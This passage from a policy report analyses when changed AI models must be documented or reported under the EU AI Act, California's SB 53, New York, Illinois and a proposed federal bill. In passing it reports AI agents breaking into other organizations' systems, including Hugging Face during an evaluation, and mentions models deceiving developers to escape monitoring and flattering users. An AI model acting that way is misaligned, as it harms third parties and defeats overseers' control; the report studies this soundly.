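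The rule is less clear for a small model that a company trains on the answers of a larger one. The Commission lists this technique, distillation, among those that blur the boundary, but does not specify when the small model's own training counts as a new pre-training run. Outsiders often could not apply the rule anyway, because developers rarely publish which run a product came from.

The broad definition also affects deadlines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and the Commission applies this deadline to a model's entire life. If a company released a model in June 2025, trained it further in 2026 and sold the result under a new version number, it would legally still be the June 2025 model, and the 2027 deadline would apply. But a company cannot escape its duties by calling a release a minor update, because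 those duties last for the model's entire life.

### When another company changes the model

Different rules apply when a company modifies someone else's model. The Commission considers the company the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

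If the original model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit is about 1.7 × 10^25. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The table applies the test to three modifications of the same systemic-risk model.

| Computing power of the modification | Share of the original | New provider if the original figure is known? | New provider if it is unknown? |
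| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2% | No | No |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 10% | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the modifying company's duties depend on whether it can find out how much computing power the original developer used. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that this is among the things developers disclose least. The modifying company could therefore have duties it would otherwise not have, because the original developer did not disclose the figure.

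Even the last row is uncertain, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. An original reported at 5 × 10^25 FLOP may have taken anything from 3.5 to 6.5 × 10^25, which puts the limit between about 1.2 and 2.2 × 10^25. The modification of 2 × 10^25 could therefore be above or below the limit.

A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its modification and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and security.

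It can also be unclear who modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's API without holding the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control of the weights a potentially important factor.

### Small modifiers and cheap changes

A third of the original training compute is a very high limit. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples, so a company that leaves the size of a model unchanged would need about a third as many examples as the original developer used to reach it. Even the modification in the table's first row, at 2 per cent of the original, took ten times the compute at which a model normally counts as general-purpose.

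The Commission set the limit this high on purpose. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach it, and explains in its *General FAQ* that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". On Hugging Face, where most models are adaptations of a few hundred others, a lower limit could have turned thousands of people who fine-tune models into providers. The limit is relative so that it applies equally to large and small models, since processing the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model. Companies can also check a number more easily than a change in abilities. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson made a similar point about the 10^23 threshold.

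The objection is that changes requiring little computing power can have large effects. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Safety* (barnoldlaw, 2026), finds that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A company may also need little training to weaken a downloaded model's refusals. Some effective methods add little to the computing power that must be counted. For example, someone who trains a model on another model's answers does not have to count the computing power used to train the other model. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

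The Commission's reasoning is a partial answer to this objection. It expects the original provider to be unable to foresee how modifications above the limit will change the risk, which implies that the provider should allow for smaller ones in its own assessment. This works reasonably well for a model behind an API, where the provider can refuse a customer or add a filter, but badly for downloadable weights, which the provider cannot recall. If the original model has no systemic risk, its provider has no duty to carry out such an assessment.

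The broader test, as worded, could still cover a company that used little compute to change a model's capabilities significantly. But the Commission gives no example of this, and its FAQ presents the one-third limit as the condition itself, so a small company could reasonably rely on the limit. The limit is a defensible way to decide who takes on the duties of a frontier developer, because a charity that adapts a chatbot to its own leaflets should not have to evaluate it for cyberattack risks. But it is a poor guide to which changes users need to hear about, and a test of the model's behaviour would be more suitable for that.

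### What a provider must keep up to date

Providers must keep their documents current even when an update does not create a new model. The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that do not sign must show compliance in other ways.

The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) requires signatories to update a model's documentation when relevant details change, including for "updated versions of the same model". They must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release on the EU market. They must also give companies that build on the model the current information intended for them, without waiting for a request. If those companies need more information to understand the model's limits or comply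 with the EU AI Act, the provider should normally answer within 14 days.

For models with systemic risk, the Code also requires a safety and security model report, in which the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) recognize in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that one model may have many versions, with different training, tools or safeguards. In the report, the provider must describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ, and include the system prompt. Anthropic could therefore cover Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one report, but would have to explain what lifting the safeguards does.

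A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. This could be a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, whether through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. It could also be a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model, or evidence that the original tests were unreliable. The Code can therefore require an update even when the model's weights have not changed.

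| Situation | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| First release of a model in the EU | Report to the AI Office by the day of release |
| Deliberate change that requires an update | New risk assessment and updated report before the change reaches the market |
| Any other reason for an update | Within a reasonable time after the company learns of it |
| One of the company's most capable models | Updated report at least every six months |
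| Company has approved an update | Access for the AI Office within five business days |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can allow a company acting in good faith to submit a report or update up to 15 business days late. The company must still send an interim version immediately, with its reasons for going ahead. The six-month rule has exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month. The Code requires each updated report to have a version number, a date and a changelog describing what changed and why, but it does not require these for the model itself.

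The company decides whether a change is material. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering came before the Code, but it changed the model's tendencies through further training, which is one of the Code's examples. Because OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle, it might still not have updated its report under the Code until users complained.

Signatories also have fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To claim this for a particular risk, a company must meet three conditions:

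- It foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- The model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

If a model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the six-monthly updates and does not have to publish a summary of the model report. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the same status can exempt the model from independent external evaluation.

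The reference model can be a model already on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, if the company knows it well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. A company may therefore compare a new release with a model that never went through the Code's full assessment. An update that changes only a model's tone would probably meet the benchmark condition easily, although users might notice it more than an improvement in the model's chemistry skills.

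### What the public can see

Most of these documents go to the authorities or to other companies.

| Document | AI Office | Companies that build on the model | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation | On request | The parts intended for them | No, though the Code encourages disclosure |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety and security model report | Yes | Only what the public sees | A shortened version, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

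The Code's documentation form would provide some of the information that model names don't. A provider has to enter a unique identifier for the model and list the publicly available versions that the documentation covers. A provider that modified an earlier model must also name that model and its version. A customer with this list could tell that two products with different numbers are legally the same model. The AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model can get this information, but an ordinary ChatGPT user has no right to it.

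Providers also use the form to submit evidence of the model's authenticity, where available, and only the authorities can see this evidence. It can be a secure hash if the model is downloadable. A web address is enough for a model that runs on the provider's servers, so even the AI Office cannot use this entry to confirm that customers are getting the model the provider tested.

### Enforcement since August 2026

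For the first year, the Commission could not penalize providers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, test models, order changes and fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name the companies. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have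 their documentation ready. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. The public might therefore have trouble telling which products a recall covered.

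The AI Office has since concentrated on incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems. It asked both companies for information because the documents they had volunteered were, in its judgment, insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases.

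In November the Commission asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). One example the Code gives of what belongs in a model report is reasoning that people find harder to read. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the reported questions, the Commission did not ask whether a company documented every version of a model.

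Checking such documentation would take technical staff. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including the computing power figures used to apply the Commission's thresholds.

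The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not alter the definition of a general-purpose model. They set a different test for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The postponed rules take effect in December 2027 for most uses, and they apply to a system already in service by then only after a significant change in its design. The Commission has said it may revise the one-third test as technology and the market develop, but it had apparently not done so by early December 2026.

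## When a changed model must be reported in United States law

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act, and several states have written their own. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the most powerful models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The Legislature did not define that phrase and left large developers to explain how they would each apply it.

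### Who must report, and what

SB 53 covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a company that trains one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

The 10^26 operations include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the update brings the model under the law, whether or not its name has changed.

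SB 53's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", so a company that adds a little training to a frontier model downloaded from another developer apparently owes no report, however differently the model then behaves. The law has no counterpart to the European test under which a company can become responsible for a model by using a third of the original training compute.

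Before or at the time of release, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them

A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its safety framework. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves certain kinds of incident, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

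A system card that contains this information meets the requirement, so the law mostly makes compulsory what the biggest developers already did voluntarily. It does not require them to give the model's identifier, name the snapshot they tested or describe what they modified. A customer could read a fully compliant report and still not know whether it was about the model answering their requests.

SB 53's deadline is stricter than earlier practice. In 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model, and explained that the release was experimental. Under SB 53, that explanation would excuse the delay only if Google had made the model available primarily to develop or evaluate it, which the law excludes from its definition of "deploy". That would be hard to argue for a model that anyone could use for their own work.

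Meta published its long report on Muse Spark 20 days after the model's launch in April 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. The delay does not establish a violation, because the law applies only if Muse Spark's training passed 10^26 operations, and Meta could have met the deadline by publishing the required summaries elsewhere. Developers rarely disclose training compute, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the law covers a model.

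### A phrase without a definition

SB 53 defines "deploy", "property" and "model weight", but not "substantially modified". Instead, each large frontier developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". If a company promised a new report whenever a model's score on a hacking test rose by ten points, and then ignored such a rise, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A violation would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only to use its judgement.

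Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework. They must still report a substantially modified model, but no one has to define in writing what counts as a substantial modification for them. This gap is a side effect of a concession to smaller developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators limited the frameworks to large developers and gave those with revenues under $500 million a less demanding transparency report.

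California could have borrowed the definition of a substantial modification from another state law, AB 2013, which requires developers to document their training data when they release or substantially modify a generative AI system. Under that law, an update is substantial if it materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. This wording is also open to argument, but it applies to every developer and focuses on what users experience.

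Leaving the test to developers has some advantages. A definition written in 2025 might have considered only training compute and missed new tools or longer reasoning time, either of which can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. The developer also knows best which changes raise the risks it has been measuring. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures".

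But the Legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, and a trigger that each company writes for itself is not standardized or objective. Two developers could make the same change and both comply with the law, even if only one published a report. Customers therefore cannot assume that a model has changed little because there is no new report. The Legislature also stated in its findings that public trust "would significantly benefit" from more information about frontier AI. Research on trust has not established this so far, and it would be hard to test with reports that companies issue for different reasons.

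California's regulators have little power to decide when a changed model must be reported. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update key definitions by regulation. In the final version, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The department must annually review the definitions of who is covered, according to the National Law Review.

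### What OpenAI's framework contains

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company complies with both SB 53 and the European Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). It is the company's official framework under the Californian law, so it should describe how OpenAI decides that a model has been substantially modified, but it does not define the phrase.

The closest passage covers updates to model reports, which OpenAI treats as equivalent to California's transparency reports. OpenAI adopts the European Code's test, under which a report must be updated if the company's case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", for example by integrations that materially increase the risk. The test could also be used in California, but OpenAI limits it to models "that are subject to the EU AI Act".

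For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether an update is needed, with exceptions that match the European Code's. This schedule does not match SB 53, which requires the report by the day the modified model is released. OpenAI could release a modified model months before the next review.

OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the report needs updating. This is closer to what California requires, but OpenAI does not commit to running the tests or specify which result would lead to a new report.

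The gap may be small in practice. OpenAI sells its main models in Europe as well as California, and if it had updated a report for the AI Office, it would have little reason to withhold the same information from Californians. OpenAI could also argue that the passage on model reports, read as a whole, describes its approach, which is all that SB 53 literally requires. Still, there is no Californian test for whether OpenAI should have published a report about a particular change.

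Anthropic has a separate document for SB 53 called the Frontier Compliance Framework. When it announced the framework, the company repeated its proposal for a federal law under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", again without explaining what would qualify. Anthropic also argued that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments.

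### How developers revise their own rules

An outsider can compare old and new versions of companies' safety frameworks to check whether companies can revise them quietly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces individual commitments across the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Framework revisions matter for model updates because they can change a developer's test for a substantial modification.

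Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For eight of them, the developer had published some account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. The other four were from xAI, which had published none. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it or how firmly it binds the company. The eight pairs with an account contained 392 material changes.

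| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That this commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the commitment or the general area, without the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

Under a strict standard, Zhu counts the last two rows as "silent", which gives the study's main figure of 64 per cent. Under a lenient standard, only the last row counts. The lenient standard is closer to the ordinary meaning of "silent", because a reader who learns that a company has revised its security commitments at least knows where to look.

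Most of the revisions loosened the frameworks. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI progress accelerating to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It later dropped the figure and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. It made this optional and did not mention the change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

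Developers also appeared less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Under the strict standard, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore seem to have described weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, but the study is not good evidence that they omitted weakenings more often.

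Meta replaced the text of version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number, as developers do when they change a model but keep its name. The original text covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, while the altered text covered only models that exceed them. Two people citing version 1.1 could therefore have disagreed about whether it applied to a particular model, and each been right about the text they had read.

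The changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them. Readers therefore have no official earlier text to check the changelog against. Anthropic does better with its voluntary safety policy. It has published marked-up copies of five revisions, but not of the largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent under the strict standard.

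The percentages depend on some close judgements. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu, who had designed the categories, settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. On whether a company had announced a change, two further Claude models agreed only moderately with the final codes, below the level usually required even for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over the boundary between the first two rows of the table, so the 30 per cent figure is the more reliable of the two. Counting by section of a framework instead of by commitment lowers the strict figure from 64 to 49 per cent.

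SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that the justification explains why a company changed its framework but need not list the changes. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 per cent for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they give no sign that it has made companies more forthcoming. OpenAI goes slightly further than the statute requires, promising in its framework to publish a changelog of material updates as well as the justifications.

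### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

People can dispute what a framework means even when its text stays the same. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy that predates the May document. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required at that level.

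OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods). GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, had not demonstrated such autonomy. But it also acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model.

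The Midas Project reasonably objects to where that clarification appeared. If OpenAI narrowed its commitment, it had to publish the modified framework with a justification, and a passage in one model's safety report is not an obvious place to do that. OpenAI had no such duty if it was only explaining what the framework had always meant. Its reading has some basis, because a model that cannot work alone for long may be less able to carry out an attack. But a company has a great deal of freedom when it both writes its own rule and decides what an ambiguous sentence in it means.

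SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exception does not excuse a failure to follow the framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework required, even if OpenAI sincerely believed its own interpretation.

Nobody in this dispute doubted that GPT-5.3-Codex needed a report, because OpenAI presented it as a new model and published a system card. A complaint about an unannounced update would be harder to bring, because the complainant would first have to show that the model had changed, and then that the change met a test for reporting that the developer may never have defined.

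### California's suit against OpenAI

California itself has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. The state filed suit on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

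OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some internal work involving Astra until it could add stronger security controls. OpenAI said the safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also proposed expanding SB 53's requirements. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in controlling AI systems, said smaller competitors might find such costs harder to absorb.

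These measures support OpenAI's claim that it takes the problem seriously, but they do not refute California's allegation, which is about the safeguards in place in July. OpenAI's later improvements to those safeguards do not prove the allegation either. The state still has to persuade the court that the company should have foreseen the attack.

The case shows the limits of a rule about new and modified models. A developer must produce a transparency report when it makes a model available to others, but these agents were running in a test. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but the public does not see these summaries. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. It also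 covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. These limits may help explain why California turned to older laws, which do not depend on whether a model was new.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are closely modeled on California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's June 2026 comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, finds that all three share the main elements, including safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting.

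| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Passed by the legislature, awaiting signature in June 2026 |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeated violation | $3 million for a repeated violation |

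New York's law became more like California's before it was final. The version the legislature first passed set penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations and prohibited releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Once the New York law takes effect, developers operating in both states will have broadly similar duties in each.

The remaining differences could affect how the states treat modified models. New York's law provides for rulemaking, so officials could specify which changes require a report without waiting for the legislature. Illinois would require large developers to undergo independent third-party audits. An auditor with access to internal records could notice that a company had changed a model considerably and published nothing, while someone who sees only the company's website usually could not.

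### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered replacing this state-by-state approach. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the bar to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. A separate House bill, H.R. 8094, also deals with model transparency.

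In July, Obernolte put forward a bill on frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but defines a large developer differently, as a company that, over the preceding three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending would therefore have to publish a framework under the bill but not under California law.

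Unlike SB 53, the bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that also "necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". Its three examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding a new feature.

All three examples concern what people can do with a model, not whether it has been retrained. In April 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o new weights that made it flatter users, but offered it through the same product, so on a literal reading it had not changed how the model was deployed. A developer would still have to report a retrained model if it counted as "new", but the bill does not define that word.

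Another part of the bill, however, implies that retraining can be a substantial modification. In explaining how to count training compute, it lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification". Congress could remove the doubt by including changes to the weights among the examples.

The second condition raises a different difficulty, because it may be circular. A developer would have to publish the process by which it decides whether a model includes a substantial modification. Suppose its framework promises a new risk assessment after every substantial modification. The reasoning would then run as follows:

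1. The developer must publish a report if it has substantially modified the model.
2. A modification is substantial only if it makes a risk assessment necessary.
3. Under the framework, a risk assessment is necessary only after a substantial modification.

These three steps are circular, since no one can use them to determine whether a modification is substantial without already knowing the answer. A developer could avoid this circularity by stating, without relying on the definition, when it will reassess a model, for example after giving it any tool that can act on a computer or after a specified rise in a test score. The definition would then work, but the developer would decide what counts as substantial.

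A court could also read "necessitates" objectively, so that a change would count if a careful developer would have reassessed the risk, whether or not the actual developer did. That reading is better for the public. If only actual reassessments counted, a company that rarely assessed its models would rarely have to report, while one that tested every small change would face more paperwork and risk more penalties.

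The bill's sponsor evidently did not expect the definition to be enough, because the bill would give an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days after enactment to issue criteria for deciding which modifications are substantial. The first frameworks would be due a year after enactment, so developers would have about six months to build the criteria into them. If the criteria named specific kinds of change, they would fix the circular definition and give all developers the same trigger, which California lacks. Criteria that only told developers to consider the risk would do little to solve either problem.

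The report would also contain more information than California's. It would have to describe any substantial modification and give its release date, and parts of the report would have to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". The bill does not require a unique identifier for the modified model, so readers might be unable to match the report to a snapshot. Each day of a violation could cost a developer up to $1 million.

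Outsiders would also have a larger role. Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verification organization. If that organization determined that a material change to a model had invalidated its earlier findings, it would have seven days to tell the developer and the government. The government could therefore learn of a change that the developer considered minor.

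If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model under the bill because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the order would normally extend to any model made by modifying its weights, however small the change. A developer could not escape the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. This rule is much easier to apply than one that depends on whether a change is significant, but it would be a poor trigger for public reports, because even the most trivial adjustment to the weights would require one.

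### One new tool under each rule

Suppose a large developer lets an existing frontier model run commands on a customer's computer, when previously it could only write them for a person to run. The model's weights and name stay the same.

| Rule | Who decides whether the change counts | Is a report due? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, large developer | The developer, under its published framework | Depends on the framework |
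| SB 53, smaller frontier developer | The developer, with no published test | Depends on its judgement |
| RAISE Act | Probably the developer, unless the state issues rules | Probably as in California |
| SB 315, if signed | Probably the developer, subject to outside audits | Probably as in California |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | The developer's published process, within federal criteria | Yes, if the change is significant and makes a risk assessment necessary |

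Under SB 53, the developer could argue that it had modified only the software around the model, since the statute defines a frontier model by its training and the tool involved none. The opposing argument is that the required report covers intended uses and catastrophic risks, both of which the tool could change. A model that can run harmful commands, rather than only write them for a person to run, might cause damage without supervision, and the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks among its risks. The second argument fits the law's purpose better, but the text does not make clear which is correct.

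OpenAI's framework suggests that the tool would require an update in Europe, because it mentions integrations that materially increase risk, but it does not indicate whether California would require one. Under AB 2013, adding the tool would probably count as a substantial modification, since it materially changes what the system can do. But that law only requires developers to document the training data, which the tool would not change.

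The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a clear answer because "adding a new feature" is one of its examples. The developer could still argue that its original assessment had allowed for such tools, so it did not need a new assessment. This would be a fair defence if the developer had tested the model with command-line access before its first release. If the defence failed, the developer would have to describe the tool in a new report and give the date it was added. In California, a developer could accept that the tool was a substantial modification and still publish a report without naming it.

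## Proposals for common version and disclosure rules

Most proposals for common rules address only one failure each. For example, a fixed identifier helps customers identify which model answered a question, but doesn't help them compare two system cards.

| Failure | Proposal | Who would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A name leads to a different model and leaves no record | Fixed identifiers and a public history of every alias | Customers, using their own logs |
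| Developers announce new models but not changed prompts or filters | A dated notice for every changed component | Auditors with access to the developer's records |
| A model behaves differently but its documents stay the same | Tests that force an update when the results move too far | The developer or outside testers |
| Terms of service discourage outside tests | Legal protection for testers acting in good faith | Courts |
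| Readers cannot compare two developers' documents | A standard template | The developer itself, unless someone sets up a certification scheme |
| A government does not know which models are in use | A national registry | The government |
| Nobody knows beforehand whether an update needs approval | A plan for future changes, approved in advance | A regulator |

### Names, alias histories and change feeds

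The least burdensome rule would require developers to give every model snapshot a unique name and never reuse it. Anthropic already promises this. Developers have to track their snapshots to know which one their servers are loading, so a start-up could comply about as easily as Google. Customers would record the name returned with each answer, but they would have to trust the developer's software to return the right one.

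Developers should also publish a history of which snapshots each alias has pointed to. Few publish a central map from aliases to snapshots, and a map that shows only the current snapshot is little help to someone reading an old log. Each entry should give the alias, the snapshot, and the times when the alias started and stopped pointing to it. A company whose records contain only `deepseek-chat` could then look up the model behind an answer from September 2025 without searching the release notes.

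During a gradual release, the date of an answer is not enough to identify the snapshot that produced it. OpenAI finished rolling out its April 2025 update to GPT-4o the day after it began, so two people using the model at the same moment could have received answers from different weights. To remove this uncertainty, the service would have to attach the snapshot's name to every answer, in the chatbot as well as the API.

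A snapshot's name identifies only the model's weights. A developer could add a separate version number for the deployed system and raise it whenever a prompt, filter or routing rule changed. Because the number would not describe the change, publishing it would not give away a trade secret or help anyone evade a filter. In April 2026, Claude Code users would have seen the number rise on the 16th, when Anthropic added two sentences to the prompt, and again on the 20th, when it removed them. They could have compared those dates with the dates of their complaints.

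A developer that announced every such change would soon publish more notices than anyone could read. Software could read them instead, but Abraham and Bucknall found a machine-readable changelog at only two of the nine developers they examined. When OpenAI fixed image encoding in GPT-6 Sol, an entry in such a changelog could have listed the date, the identifier, the faulty component, whether any weights had changed and which tests to rerun. An app that handles only text could have ignored the entry automatically, while a photo app could have rerun its tests within the hour.

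Chatbot users would still need a short summary in plain language. Of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API, only Mistral included chatbot updates in its developer changelog. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that later studies could measure what share of deployed versions is missing from a changelog and what share of retired versions disappeared without notice. Researchers would have to monitor the services continuously to measure this.

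Developers could also adapt semantic versioning by using the numbers to record what they had done to a model, since nobody can promise that a language model's answers will stay compatible. The first number could rise with a new pretraining run, the second with any further training, and the third with a change to the software or instructions around the weights. If GPT-4o had been at version 4.5.2 in April 2025, the update that made its answers flattering would have been 4.6.0, and users would have known from the start that OpenAI had trained the model further. Sunday night's change to the prompt would have made it 4.6.1, and on Monday users would have begun returning to 4.5.2.

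Developers could apply this rule without judging how important a change was. That would help, because the Hugging Face model owners whom Ajibode and colleagues studied often seemed to choose between major and minor numbers arbitrarily. The first number would also usually match the European Commission's definition of a model. But the numbers would not show how much a change mattered to users, because further training would raise the second number whether it altered one answer in a thousand or one in three.

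### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall would make disclosure depend partly on how a model behaves. They propose to replace legal phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each of which leads to a different duty:

- The capability trigger applies if benchmark scores move beyond a set limit, if the model's refusals in a fixed safety test change significantly, or if it gains a dangerous ability it did not have before. The developer must then repeat the full safety evaluation.
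- The drift trigger applies if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a set limit, for example in their content or in how often they follow a required format. The developer must update its documents.
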